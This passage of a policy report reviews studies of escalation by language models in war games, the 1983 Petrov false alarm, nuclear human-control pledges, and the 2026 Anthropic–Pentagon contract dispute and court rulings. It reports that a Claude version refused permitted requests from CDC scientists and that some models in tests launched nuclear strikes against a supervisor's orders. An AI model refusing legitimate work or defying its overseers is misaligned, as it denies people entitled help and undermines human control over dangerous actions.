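Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, suspect that the games themselves produce much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

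They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so it is unclear which difference from Payne's game mattered. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model to separate the effects of goals and menus. *The Prompt War* (2025) similarly argues that long games between models produce patterns too complex to trace to simple causes. It instead varies factors such as whether 65 or 25 percent of the public supports an intervention.

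Models may also repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on Cold War strategy books could likewise reproduce a nuclear crisis described in them.

A short instruction can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 (57 percent), and it stopped launching nuclear attacks. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

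With one model and ten runs per version, the evidence is too thin for that conclusion. It does show how much users can influence a model's advice, but an officer who can make that advice less escalatory with fewer than 50 words could probably make it more escalatory with as few. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that advised giving in to every threat would score very well, even though its advice might invite an attack.

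Better reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models in 2025 and found that models still made catastrophic choices even with enhanced reasoning. Some models in the tests launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced most of the models used in all these experiments.

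Both people and AI models can grow harsher as a crisis continues. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four exercises, three of which had a second round. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The closest model matched the students' choices 54 percent of the time in the first round, but no model matched more than 33 percent in the second. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so a model can give a reassuring explanation for a severe action.

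### When people receive the advice

No state is known to let a model decide on war, so it matters more whether a model's advice changes what people do. Few experiments have tested this in a crisis. In an Arctic war game from George Mason University's National Security Institute, people playing NATO members faced a Russian side run by AI. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) concludes that AI can put sustained pressure on human decision-makers, but the game used AI as an opponent rather than an adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how people at the US Military Academy and members of the public respond to advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, but their task is to identify a target, not to decide whether to escalate.

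Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes it likely that AI advice would have some effect on decisions in a crisis. The effect would not necessarily be dangerous, since people may also trust advice to show restraint. A direct test would put expert teams in the same simulated crisis and give a random half of them an AI adviser. The European Leadership Network argues for experimental war games on decision-support AI.

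Such a test would need many players. If 10 percent of teams normally resorted to nuclear weapons and an AI adviser raised that to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the average team size in Lamparth's study, that would be about 1,800 experts.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. The computer rated the alarm highly reliable, but Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the command bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was false. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on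 high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

Petrov caught the error by comparing the alarm with information the satellite computer did not take into account. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He later admitted that he had been far from certain.

The Petrov case shows that an automated system can report a false attack with great confidence for a reason its designers missed, and that a person can catch the mistake. But Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, since he had no authority to launch anything and senior commanders might also have waited for radar confirmation. One success also does not show how often people succeed. Aboard the USS *Vincennes* five years later, crew members contradicted the computer when it was right. If a human check had failed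 in a nuclear crisis, few people might be left to study it, so the surviving cases make such checks look better than they are.

### What nuclear powers have promised

On November 16, 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

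The American and Chinese statement covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention warning systems, intelligence or advice. A president could therefore abide by it while relying on AI for all three. The statement also provides no way to verify compliance.

Britain, France and the United States went further in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers warning and advice, but the promise does not keep AI out of either. An officer who forwarded a machine's assessment without checking it might satisfy the wording. In 1983, the Soviet Union would have met both standards whatever Petrov had reported, because people would still have passed on the warning and made the decision.

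### Could AI steady a crisis?

Some people expect AI to make crises safer, chiefly by giving leaders better warning. Software could compare satellite, radar and other data faster than a crew can, notice that an alarm fits a known fault, and give leaders more time. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

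(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or about 9 percent.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the probability that any given alarm was real would rise to about 50 percent. Leaders would then have more reason to act on any alarm, including the false ones that remained.

A second, independent sensor helps more. If an equally good radar system detects nothing after the first alarm, the probability of an attack falls from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. Petrov had a rough version of this check. An AI system that merged both sets of data could weaken this check if the satellite alarm influenced how the software interpreted the radar data. AI would therefore do most to prevent escalation if it kept the sources separate and showed leaders where the sources conflicted.

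Lamparth and colleagues, though wary of using models to advise on war, accept that cheap simulated games could help states look for ways to avoid accidental escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that not knowing a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once states are already fighting below the nuclear level. If so, adopting AI may add little to the risk of a war starting but could make one harder to contain. AI that could locate a rival's missiles would still threaten deterrence.

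The optimists would have support if expert teams with an AI adviser escalated less often than teams without one, and if AI-assisted crews rejected more false alarms without missing more simulated attacks. The advice would also have to stay the same when someone reworded, translated or repeated the question. The pessimists would be right if advised teams escalated more given the same facts, or if officers accepted false alarms that they would have rejected on their own.

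Testing whether warning software dismisses false alarms is easier than testing whether it recognizes an attack, because armed forces can replay past false alarms, like the one in 1983, but can only simulate an attack. Every real-world alarm of a nuclear missile attack on record was false, so software trained only on that record could score perfectly by dismissing them all.

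## Who may set limits on military use?

Governments made the promises about AI and nuclear weapons. For most other military uses of AI, the company that builds a model can also try to set limits through its contract. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over whether a seller may forbid a use that the law allows.

### From contract terms to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon knew of both limits when it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance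 and when it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

The dispute began that fall, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

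American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on January 3. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took a question from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had raised nothing with its partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters." Amodei, its chief executive, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

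Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defense needs.

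Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He called the two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

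On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

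The formal determination followed on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The next morning he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on March 9. Section 3252 of the military code, passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign suppliers, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and can cover "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. Notice & Comment, a law blog, called the 2018 act rarely used and noted that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary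 procurement.

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

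In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misapplied Section 3252. Unrebutted evidence showed that once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model, or shut it down. Government lawyers then dropped the claim about a remote switch and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

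On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. The majority held that motive was irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The judges also found that Hegseth acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

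The rulings conflict on why Hegseth acted, but they conflict less than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin's position on sabotage is stronger on the facts because nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had planned any. The majority is right that a buyer who needs frequent updates depends on whoever trains them, and Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models increases that dependence. But every maker of frontier models trains new versions, so the same reasoning could apply to all of them. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

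### Where the dispute stands

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago," according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. These comments concern popularity and speed, and Michael gave no error rates.

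In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the South Korean reporter 정 (2026) writes that the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, which it had originally planned to do by the end of August. The government as a whole has been less consistent. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

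On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated work with defense contractors.

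### What the other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on February 27, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, as The Intercept (2026) reported. These terms sound like Anthropic's limits, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes," according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

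| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited by contract | Company "red line" against directing them; contract refers to existing law and policy | No separate limit announced with the agreements |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited by contract | Company "red line"; contract refers to existing law and policy | No separate limit announced with the agreements |
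| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters, and its staff | Not public |

The seven companies are Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. The phrase about lawful operational use comes from *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), and individual contracts may contain more detail. Google had already changed its published principles in February 2025, removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

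OpenAI conceded more in its contract than Anthropic was willing to, but it may have kept more control in practice. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI runs and updates filters on its own system, and says they let it check that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement," including Anthropic's. The Intercept objected that the public has no proof of this.

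OpenAI also says it will not install its models on "edge devices," such as the computer inside a drone. That commitment would still allow the hypothetical program Dispatcher, described earlier, to run in a distant data center, pick targets and send drones to attack them. The limit on weapons is also no stricter than the rules it refers to, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target.

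According to a passage quoted in drew337494's *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so a later change would not loosen it. If that holds, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would keep applying to OpenAI's models even after the Pentagon rewrites it.

### How the contract tools work

A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause gives up the right to forbid anything the law permits. Suppose the Lapwing's maker wanted to use a frontier model to recognize missile launchers. No law binding the United States bans such a weapon, so a vendor that had signed the clause could not forbid this use. Only the Pentagon's own checks would remain, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited the project.

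The clause does not guarantee that a model will do what its user asks. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nobody had forbidden the work. That version had been trained for the general public, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A buyer who wants a model without such refusals has to specify that separately and test for it.

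NSPM-11 adds two stronger tools. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. A single refusal might not count as acting "repeatedly," but the threat would still put pressure on a company that depends on government work. The memorandum also bars vendors from disabling a system that troops already use.

That bar makes sense because a unit under attack should not lose its software over a contract dispute. But if the Lapwing's maker discovered that the latest classifier mistook tractors for launchers, it could only warn the army, not switch the classifier off. The army would have to decide whether to stop using it, possibly in the middle of an offensive. The bar could also cause trouble for OpenAI if officials decided that a filter blocking a request during an operation amounted to disabling the system.

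### Who should decide?

Hegseth's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a chief executive in San Francisco. Amodei agrees that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions." They disagree about whether a company makes such a decision when it refuses a use in advance.

Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and offering exceptions is more generous than prohibiting a use outright. But granting exceptions by phone would work badly in a war.

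*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) also quotes a senior official as saying that the limits left considerable gray area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use. The complaint is reasonable. Officials and experts cannot agree on what it means for a weapon to select a target, so a contract that bans "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it is likely to cause disputes. With eight vendors, an officer might also face eight sets of definitions. Clearer wording would resolve much of this without requiring companies to give up their limits.

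Thayer (2026) makes a related case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the department and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses. This concern was most serious when the Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks. Michael told Fortune (2026) that the leadership had a "whoa moment" when it saw how dependent it was. Buying from several companies solves the problem of dependence, whichever side is right about limits.

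The companies' best argument is that they know their products. An engine maker can warn that an engine will fail above a certain temperature without claiming authority over how the air force operates. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." The Pentagon can run its own tests, but it has lost many of the people who would run them, which makes a manufacturer's warning more valuable.

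This argument supports the limit on weapons much better than the one on surveillance. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is an engineering question, and the answer may change as models improve. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on the political question of whether the government should assemble purchased data into files on its citizens. The company can still decline to take part, as any seller can, but a lasting remedy requires a law.

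Lin, Amodei and Hegseth all accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The dispute is over whether it may also punish a company that refuses. Managers can be candid about what a model does badly if their company would lose only the contract by refusing, but they have a reason to keep doubts to themselves if it could also lose customers across the defense industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

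A company's refusal is a weak safeguard because it stops a military use only if every capable rival also refuses. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude within eight months.

### What Congress has done

The argument that elected government should set the limits applies to Congress as well as the president, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. An "any lawful use" clause would make it easier for Congress to set limits, because a congressional ban would immediately apply to every vendor's model, without anyone renegotiating a contract.

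| Measure | What it requires | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2026 | Notice to Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09; legal reviews in the yearly weapons report; a team and a common framework for assessing AI models | Law since December 2025 | Any power for Congress to stop a waiver; reports on decision-support software |
| Senate committee's defense bill, fiscal 2027 | Ways to supervise, stop and manually control a system; records behind each target selection; a repository of failures and near misses | Approved in committee | A definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
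| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Security and incident reports from large AI contractors | Proposed in October 2026 | Contractors with smaller deals |

The fiscal 2026 act mostly gives Congress information, and lawmakers may learn of a waiver only after troops have used the weapon. Section 1533 set deadlines of June 2026 for the assessment team and June 2027 for its framework. A model that the Pentagon adopts within 30 days of release could be several generations out of date before there is a common standard for judging it.

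The committee bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by writing some of the directive's testing rules into law. The House and Senate must agree on a final text before any of it binds the Pentagon, and negotiators often drop provisions at that stage. Even if enacted in full, the bill would not settle the argument with Anthropic, because it regulates how autonomous weapons work and does not address whether a general-purpose language model is reliable enough to control one.

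Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote the October bill. As Vincent describes it, the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of judging them material. The Pentagon would have 180 days after passage to write the regulations.

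The bill would partly make up for the bar on disabling fielded systems, because a vendor that cannot switch off a faulty model would at least have to report the fault. Seven days is a long time in a war, however, since American forces would carry out about 2,400 strikes in that time at the average pace of the Iran campaign. The $100 million threshold could also exempt a small company such as the Lapwing's maker, even though its software selects targets. Because the reporting duties fall on contractors, a faulty model could stay in use after an officer was warned about it, unless another rule required its removal or a cautious commander ordered it.
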